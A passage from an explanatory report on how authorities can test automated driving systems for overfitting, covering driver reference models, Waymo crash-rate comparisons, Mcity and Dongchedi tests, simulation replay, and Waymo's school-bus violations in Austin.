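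Even with these reservations, the benchmark is still unreliable. The two models are supposed to represent the same kind of driver, but they deviate from real people in opposite directions in the same encounters, so an ADS could pass when compared with one model and fail when compared with the other.

An examiner can still use the two models together. If the automated driving system collides, or needs an intervention to prevent a collision, in an encounter that both models handle safely, that is strong evidence against the system. If only the more cautious model avoids the collision, the examiner should look more closely before blaming the system.

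The comparison also depends on how the examiner describes the encounter. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) points out that the UN method assumes particular ways of reducing each situation to a few numbers. The paper applies the driver models both to traffic situations as recorded and to simplified versions of them. The difference matters for cut-ins, because a simplified version may assume a steady sideways movement where the real driver hesitated, drifted back and then moved across. For a road encounter, the examiner has the full recording and should use it.

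Realistic behaviour is hard to achieve even when a model learns from the manoeuvre it has to reproduce. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) examined a published model intended for vehicle controllers, not for approval. The study trained the model on each of 3,279 human lane changes from motorway recordings. In the same conditions, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest.

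They recommend checking first whether a model chooses the same manoeuvre as a person, and then whether people accept its timing and distances. An authority could ask a manufacturer for both checks before accepting a new reference model.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's own reference model, NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), represents a sober, alert driver who is already looking in the right direction when another road user becomes dangerous. That is a higher standard than a real population of drivers, who sometimes look away at the wrong moment. But the model mainly covers how a driver responds to a conflict, and a careful driver might have avoided the conflict by slowing down earlier.

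Waymo also uses models of people to predict how other road users would have reacted to its cars. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020), the modelled people respond when events differ from what they expected, and Waymo calibrated the models using real collisions and near-collisions.

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that drivers in identical situations react at different times, partly because their attention varies. For simplicity, they let each model produce only one response to a given situation. In the cut-in at 40 km/h, if careful drivers take between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds to start braking and then brake as model 1 does, they need between 20.2 and 28.0 metres. At a gap of 24 metres, some of them would crash and others would not. A model that gives a probability of collision would describe this better than one that classifies the collision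 as either preventable or unpreventable.

Simulation is also useful for judging interventions on a test drive. When a safety driver took control, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if its software had kept driving. If the car's simulated path overlapped with another road user's recorded path, a model estimated how that person would have reacted. In more than 99.9% of the cases where automated driving ended, there was no simulated contact.

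### What a driver model can show about overfitting

Driver models suit a single test drive, because an examiner can apply one to each critical encounter without waiting for crashes. The examiner can also use them to sort encounters by difficulty. For example, a cut-in with a 30-metre gap at a closing speed of 40 km/h looks quite different from one with a 22-metre gap at 30 km/h, but in both, model 1 would match the other vehicle's speed with between 5 and 6 metres to spare. If the ADS handles the first on the track and fails the second on the road, the examiner has some reason to suspect overfitting.

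This method is only as accurate as the driver model it uses. If model 1 brakes too late in some kinds of cut-in but not in others, the estimate of their relative difficulty will be wrong. Checking the result with model 2, and with real drivers on a track where that is safe, would make the result more convincing.

A developer can also overfit an ADS to a published driver model. Because UN Regulation 157 gives the formula, the developer can calculate exactly which cut-ins count as preventable and tune the ADS to pass only those. The system might then brake adequately at a gap of 25 metres but badly at 23, even though a good driver would manage both. An examiner can check for this by testing gaps on both sides of the limit and seeing whether performance drops suddenly there.

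Recorded interventions raise the same problem, because Waymo adds them to a library that it uses to test later software. Schwall and colleagues therefore used the software that was running at the time of each event, since newer versions had been improved using those events. An authority that replays an intervention should do the same, because a later version's success would only show that it can handle a known scenario.

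### Comparing crash rates

For a service that already runs without drivers, the most direct comparison with human drivers is crashes per mile. The comparison is valid only if both crash rates cover the same kinds of events in similar places.

Crash rates for automated systems and human drivers are easy to compare wrongly, as Waymo's early figures show. Schwall and colleagues reported every contact over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven with a safety driver on board. There were 47, or 7.7 per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figures for American drivers give about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was about four times as high, but this doesn't show that it drove worse, because the human figure leaves out contacts that were never reported.

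Of Waymo's 47 contacts, 29 happened only in simulations of what would have followed if the safety driver had not intervened. Waymo also counted every touch, however slight, whereas people rarely report a scraped bumper. Only eight events involved an airbag that went off or would have been expected to.

The safety driver changed the kinds of crash as well as their number.

| Type of collision | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts | Share of US collisions |
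|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the road, hitting a fixed object or rolling over | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 34% |
| Vehicles meeting at an angle | 1 | 14 | 27% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 | 11% |
| Head-on or sideswipe in opposite directions | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| A pedestrian or cyclist striking the car | 1 | 2 | Under 0.5% |

In all 14 of the actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car. The simulations add 14 collisions at an angle, most of which the safety driver had prevented. Someone who saw only the actual contacts would miss these and attribute almost all of the risk to other people's inattention. An authority that compares a supervised fleet with human crash rates therefore needs the simulated outcomes too, although they depend on Waymo's own models.

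It is encouraging that the Waymo cars hit no fixed objects, but the American figures come from all kinds of roads. The Waymo cars used roads with limits of up to 45 mph and did not run without a driver in heavy rain or dust storms. All five authors worked for Waymo.

The company's driverless record is now much larger. Its figures to June 2026, given earlier by city, imply about 182 crashes with a reported injury in 271 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. There was no safety driver in the cars to prevent crashes.

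Location has a large effect on the comparison. Human drivers covering the same miles in each city would have had about 1,024 such crashes at Waymo's benchmark rates, so Waymo's total is 82% lower. If the Phoenix benchmark applied everywhere, the reduction would be only about 65%. The 82% figure is more appropriate because the cars drove many of their miles in San Francisco, where the human benchmark is much higher. Waymo also adjusts for districts within a city to account for where the cars drove.

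Under-reporting affects human crash data more than ADS data. Suppose an ADS has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles and police records show 2.0 for human drivers, but a third of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. The true human rate is then 3.0, and the ADS's reduction is 73% instead of 60%. Adjusting for this is reasonable in principle, but it always makes the ADS look better, so the result should be shown with and without the adjustment.

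The Atlanta rate is uncertain partly because it is based on only about seven crashes. A standard 95% interval for that count runs from 2.8 to 14.4 crashes, or 0.33 to 1.68 per million miles, which is 74% to 95% below Waymo's Atlanta benchmark. In Phoenix, with about 52 crashes, the corresponding range is 62% to 78%.

These intervals are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact, which it is not. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the large difference between Waymo's and IIHS's results for San Francisco, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the intervals do not include. But IIHS also found fewer crashes overall, so that conclusion does not depend on Waymo's own method.

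The human rates include drunk drivers, teenagers and old cars without automatic braking. The comparison is still fair for deciding whether to allow the service, since these drivers and cars are part of the traffic it may replace. But it is weaker evidence that the system matches a competent and careful driver. In the imaginary city described earlier, the careful drivers' rate was 31% below the average, so an ADS would have to beat the average by at least that much to match them. Waymo's overall reduction would be more than enough there, but the gap between careful and average drivers could be larger in the cities where Waymo operates.

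Crash rates are useful for judging a service with a long record, but not a single test drive. They are also weak evidence about whether the system is overfitted when the developer has prepared for the streets, as Waymo does. However, a low rate over many millions of miles does put an upper limit on the harm that any overfitting has caused in the service so far.

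## Checking the result with unseen tests and service data

Waymo built its crash record over years of service, but an authority has to decide on approval before service begins. The authority's 500 km test drive may include one tight cut-in or none. An assessor can cover rare situations by staging them with values the developer does not know, and by replaying events from the drive in simulation with small changes. Monitoring after approval can catch some of what both methods miss.

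### Random tests with undisclosed values

In a random test, the authority announces the type of situation and the range of values, but not the values it will use. For cut-ins, it might announce closing speeds of 10 to 50 km/h, gaps of 10 to 40 metres and several types of vehicle. The test then has six steps:

1. The developer hands over the final software, as it does for the test drive.
2. A computer draws the speeds, gap, sideways movement and vehicle type for each run, and the assessor stores the draw.
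3. The assessor removes any combination in which no driver could avoid a collision.
4. The ADS drives the drawn cut-ins and the known ones with the same software.
5. The assessor groups the runs by the braking they require and compares the failure rates within each group.
6. The drawn values then count as known to that developer, so a repeat test needs a new draw.

This test detects tuning to particular values, such as speeds. A car that brakes well for a vehicle at 10 km/h but late for one at 15 km/h will probably fail some of the runs. But the test misses tuning to anything that stays the same in every run, such as an empty background or a dummy that moves stiffly. It also can't show how the car handles situations that nobody thought to include.

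Suppose a system fails in 5% of the announced range. The chance that 59 random runs include at least one failure is:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

If the system fails at one value, that is a reason to test more values close to it. To measure the performance gap, the assessor needs the larger numbers of encounters calculated earlier.

### Mcity's two-part test

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe a test developed at Mcity, the University of Michigan's proving ground. They applied it mainly in simulation to Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS.

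The "Driver Licensing Test" has 14 scenarios, which represent 71.5% of the crash types in city driving. For the cut-in, the team extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the car must brake at each combination of gap and relative speed. It rated difficulty by how rarely human drivers brake that hard. After leaving out trivial and impossible cases, the team divided the remaining combinations into cells, with smaller cells where the risk was higher, and tested the centre of each cell three times. The system failed the scenario if it collided in any of these tests.

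Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It failed 14 of the 46 cut-in cases. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a crosswalk, but in only 7 of 33 where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. In one of these failures, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start and the risk was low, but the car braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s².

A system tuned only to crosswalk tests would produce the same pattern. However, Liu and colleagues do not report which tests Autoware's developers had used, so the cause could equally be a function that the developers had not built.

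An Mcity webinar notice says that the licensing test uses "random scenario generation", but the published method uses the centres of grid cells. The grid ensures that the test does not miss a large part of the range, but a developer who knows the method could calculate the centres and tune the system to them. Drawing a random point inside each cell would keep the coverage and make such tuning much harder.

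Mcity's "Driving Intelligence Test" puts the system in simulated traffic that differs on every lap of a fixed route. Because dangerous events are rare, the simulator makes them more frequent and then corrects for this in the result. Suppose a driver runs a red light in front of the car once in 10,000 laps of normal traffic, and the simulator raises this to once in 10 laps. Each resulting crash then counts as only a thousandth of a crash. If the car crashes in this way 20 times in 1,000 laps, the estimate is:

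crash rate = (20 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.00002 per lap

From about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Even at that rate, it would have a 39% chance of completing a 500 km (311-mile) drive without a crash.

The test also revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. The crash rate excludes laps in which the car got stuck, so an assessor should report those laps separately.

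Liu and colleagues say the random traffic reduces the risk of "gaming the test". This is true of individual encounters, but the route stays the same, and developers could practise in the simulator because it is open source. The other cars also follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that may have favoured some rule-based planners in the simulation studies. Because the test gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, it could not detect overfitting in how Autoware interprets camera images.

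The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 with driver assistance on the real track, using a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but they came from only two scenarios. Even if the cases were independent, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

Mcity has also put commercial systems through the licensing test and found deficiencies that developers had to correct, according to an opinion piece in The Hill. That is a good use of the test, but a system that passes after such corrections needs to pass new test cases before approval.

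### Unfamiliar hazards on a Chinese motorway

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi published tests of 36 models with driver assistance. The organisers closed a real motorway for several days, according to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025). ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that the tests used mannequins and mock vehicles. The hazards included a charging wild boar and a stationary lorry in a dark construction zone, according to EVMagz.

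Luo (2025), in *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*, reports that the test had six motorway scenarios and nine city scenarios, and that the average pass rate was 35.74%. In the construction zone at night, 47% of the cars avoided the danger, and 58% stopped for a child who ran into the road. Fifteen models failed every motorway scenario. Tesla's cars passed five of the six and the Xiaomi SU7 passed one, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test*.

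Critics told the media that Dongchedi had not controlled the conditions well enough and alleged that people had interfered with some runs or that something had blocked the sensors. Dongchedi replied that all cars had faced the same conditions and that the results applied only to those scenarios. Most carmakers said little about the method. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) reports that HIMA, a group of brands backed by Huawei, declined to comment but put the word "test" in quotation marks. A manager at Voyah, which had not taken part, accepted that unusual obstacles were a problem across the industry.

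The most serious weakness is that each car attempted each scenario only once. A car with an even chance of passing each motorway scenario would still pass at least five of the six about 11% of the time. The number of runs is also unclear. Electrek's headline mentions 216 crashes, but that figure is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios, and ChinaEVHome counts 183 motorway tests.

Elon Musk said that Tesla achieved the top result in Dongchedi's test without access to local training data. If so, a car can handle unfamiliar hazards without much preparation on local roads. But the test does not show which cars were overfitted, because Dongchedi did not compare the hazards with familiar ones of the same difficulty. EVMagz reports that most cars passed the emergency-braking scenario and many struggled with the more complex ones, possibly just because those were harder.

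An authority could use similar hazards to measure overfitting if it paired each one with a standard test at the same speed and distance, such as a dummy boar with a dummy pedestrian, and ran each pair many times. It should also record pedal, steering and sensor data to check any claim of interference.

### Replaying the drive with small changes

On a test drive, the ADS may handle a difficult encounter well because it has a general skill or because the encounter resembles one it was tuned on. An assessor can investigate which is the case by replaying the encounter in simulation.

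The assessor should select some ordinary encounters as well as the failures and near-failures, since a system can get through an ordinary encounter by luck. The simulator first replays each encounter unchanged, with the software from the drive. If the simulated car does not behave much as the real one did, the replay is not accurate enough to use. The assessor then changes one thing at a time and repeats the run. Some changes, such as the size of a gap, should alter the difficulty, and others, such as the colour of a van, should alter only the appearance. If a result is surprising, the assessor stages that version of the encounter on a track.

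A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows why both kinds of change are necessary. A Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo also said its model showed that a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

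Suppose the car braked at 7.6 m/s² and hit the child at 6 mph (2.7 m/s). With half a metre less room, the impact speed would have been:

√(2.7² + 2 × 7.6 × 0.5) ≈ 3.9 m/s, or about 8.6 mph

The car would have stopped in time with another half metre. Such a small change in distance can turn a failure into a pass without any overfitting, so the assessor should compare impact speeds as well as count collisions.

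A change in appearance should barely affect when the car brakes. If a different coat on the child delayed the braking by half a second, the car would travel another 3.8 metres and hit her before it began to brake. That result would suggest that the system had learned to recognise particular clothing, though testers would also need to check the contrast between the coat and the background.

Replaying a recorded drive in a simulator can detect tuning to particular distances, movements and appearances, but only in the situations that arose during the drive. It also misses overfitting in perception if the simulator supplies exact positions instead of sensor data. Recorded road users do not react to the simulated car. If it brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. A model can control the car behind instead,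 but then the result depends partly on the model.

### What the ISO standard asks of a simulator

An assessor who relies on simulation needs evidence that the simulator is accurate enough. In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (WMG, University of Warwick, 2023) had recommended such a qualification process, and WMG later co-led work on the standard with Transport Canada.

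According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the standard calls for qualification at three levels: the simulator's performance, its development process, and its use. It can support the evidence for approval under UN Regulation 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

To check the simulator's performance, an assessor could run the same cut-ins in simulation and on a track and compare when the car brakes and how far it travels. To check the development process, the assessor could ask who checked the simulator and what happened to the errors they found. The assessor could also ask whether the simulator suits the particular test. Accurate results for cut-ins on dry roads, for example, would not justify using it for pedestrians at night.

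A performance check can look better than it is when it reuses the data that shaped the simulator. Liu and colleagues used Michigan crash data to set how often simulated drivers make mistakes in Mcity's simulator, then compared the simulator's crash rate with the same data. Simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and human drivers on Michigan's roads crashed 3.00 times, but a close match was to be expected. Comparing the simulator with crashes from years they had not used would have been a stronger test.

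Even an accurate simulator does not make known scenarios new to the developer, so the assessor still has to choose others.

### Monitoring after approval

A fleet meets rare situations far more often than a test car does. Suppose an ADS fails in 0.1% of its encounters with some hazard, and its fleet meets the hazard 1,000 times a week. The fleet will average one failure a week, with a 95% chance of at least one within three weeks. A test car that met the same hazard 30 times would have only a 3% chance of failing at least once.

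Approval rules already include monitoring, but to make it useful for detecting overfitting, the authority should agree on the details before service begins:

1. The operator counts all encounters with each important situation, not just failures, so that the authority can calculate a rate.
2. It records the software version and location for every encounter.
3. The authority collects evidence from outside the company too, such as police reports and cameras on buses, because a car does not record a failure that it did not notice.
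4. The authority sets a failure rate above which it will restrict the service.
5. After a software fix, the assessor tests new variations of the failed encounters, and the operator continues to count.

Monitoring vehicles in service can detect a system that is overfitted to its entire approval process, including the real-world test drive. But it detects the fault only after the public has been exposed to it, and a high failure rate does not reveal the cause. Monitoring also misses weaknesses that appear only in conditions the fleet has not yet encountered.

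### Waymo and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and remain stopped while children get on or off. Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to do this in Austin, despite the company's extensive road experience.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes one reason Waymo cars failed to stay stopped for school buses. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After this release, the system sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

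| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known case of the fault |
| 25 September to 14 November | Violations that lead to 12 citations linked to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car with the fix passes a school bus in Austin |
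| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles |

The fix was complete eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo's monitoring had detected that case, but its engineers identified the fault only in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent.

The number of violations depends on who counted them and when. Austin ISD, the city's school district, reported 19 since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, in a letter in NHTSA's file. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, though some of those cars may not have received the fix yet. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. According to the district, Waymo refused to stop. Blad reports that by late January, Austin had counted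 23 violations and Atlanta's schools nine. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that at least four happened after the update.

NHTSA's new inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix. But its total is confidential, and an inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). No account of these violations reports a collision.

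The weekly rate of incidents can fall even if most of them happened after the fix. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 20 in the 36 school weeks after it. Then 63% came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 1.3 to 0.6. A proper comparison also needs the number of stopped buses the cars met. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country and handle them better than people do, but a weekly violation count for Austin alone cannot confirm that.

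### Overfitting, missing coverage or a wrong rule?

Waymo's account of the original fault suggests that the software implemented a rule incorrectly. The car responded to the bus by stopping, but the software then prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped. Waymo released the software with this fault, so its tests had either omitted the situation, which would be a gap in coverage, or failed to reveal the problem. Overfitting is a plausible explanation only if the August release passed school-bus tests that its developers had used for tuning and then failed in comparable encounters on the road. Waymo's recall report does not describe those tests.

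The later incidents may have other causes. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a car stopped on 12 January for a school bus with its lights flashing and sent a query to a remote worker about whether the signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The worker made the immediate error, though the car had needed help to tell whether the signals were active.

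Other evidence also suggests more than one problem. NewsNation's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus incidents* describes videos in which cars drove past a bus without stopping, or stopped beside it, whereas the fault in the recall report concerns cars that were stopping or had already stopped. Atlanta's nine violations date back to May 2025, so the August release cannot explain any that happened before it. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the Austin district discussed collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" in December, which suggests that the system may have had too few examples of some signals.

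An investigator with access to Waymo's records and software could separate these explanations in four steps:

- Run the original encounters on the software from before August, the August release and the fixed version. If only the August release drives on, that supports Waymo's account of the cause.
- Rerun the school-bus tests that Waymo used before the August release. If the release passes these but fails in new encounters of similar difficulty, that is evidence of overfitting. If there were no tests in which the car had to wait for a bus, the problem was missing coverage.
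- Check what the car perceived in each later incident. If it recognised the bus, lights and stop arm correctly but still drove on, the fault lies in its rules or planning. If it missed one particular pattern of lights, the investigator should look for that pattern in the training data.
- Change the light pattern, the lane and the length of the stop in the incidents that Waymo used to develop the fix. If the fixed version handles the originals but fails in the variations, Waymo has overfitted the fix to the known incidents.

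On the public evidence, the original fault was a wrong rule that testing failed to catch, and there is no direct evidence of overfitting. An overfitted fix could explain some of the later incidents, but so could mistakes by remote workers or signals the system had rarely encountered.

### Deciding what to do with the results

The authority should apply the following table separately to each type of situation, because a car can be good at crossings and poor at cut-ins. It should define what counts as a good result before testing, and compare encounters of similar difficulty. If the drive included too few encounters of some type, the authority should treat the road result for that type as missing rather than good, and it needs random tests instead.

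| Known tests | Road | Likely explanation | What the authority should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The system handles this type of situation in general, or the developer had prepared for the roads | Check that the roads were new, run random tests with rarer values, then approve with monitoring if the results hold up |
| Good | Bad | Overfitting, a road that was harder in ways nobody measured, or a sensor problem | Withhold approval, compare with human drivers, replay the failures with small changes and repeat them on a track |
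| Bad | Good | A problem specific to the test, such as the dummy's appearance, or luck on the road | Do not let the drive cancel out the failed tests; find the cause, correct it and test again with new values |
| Bad | Bad | A general weakness, possibly with overfitting as well if the road result is much worse | Refuse approval for this situation, and require new tests and a new drive after any correction |
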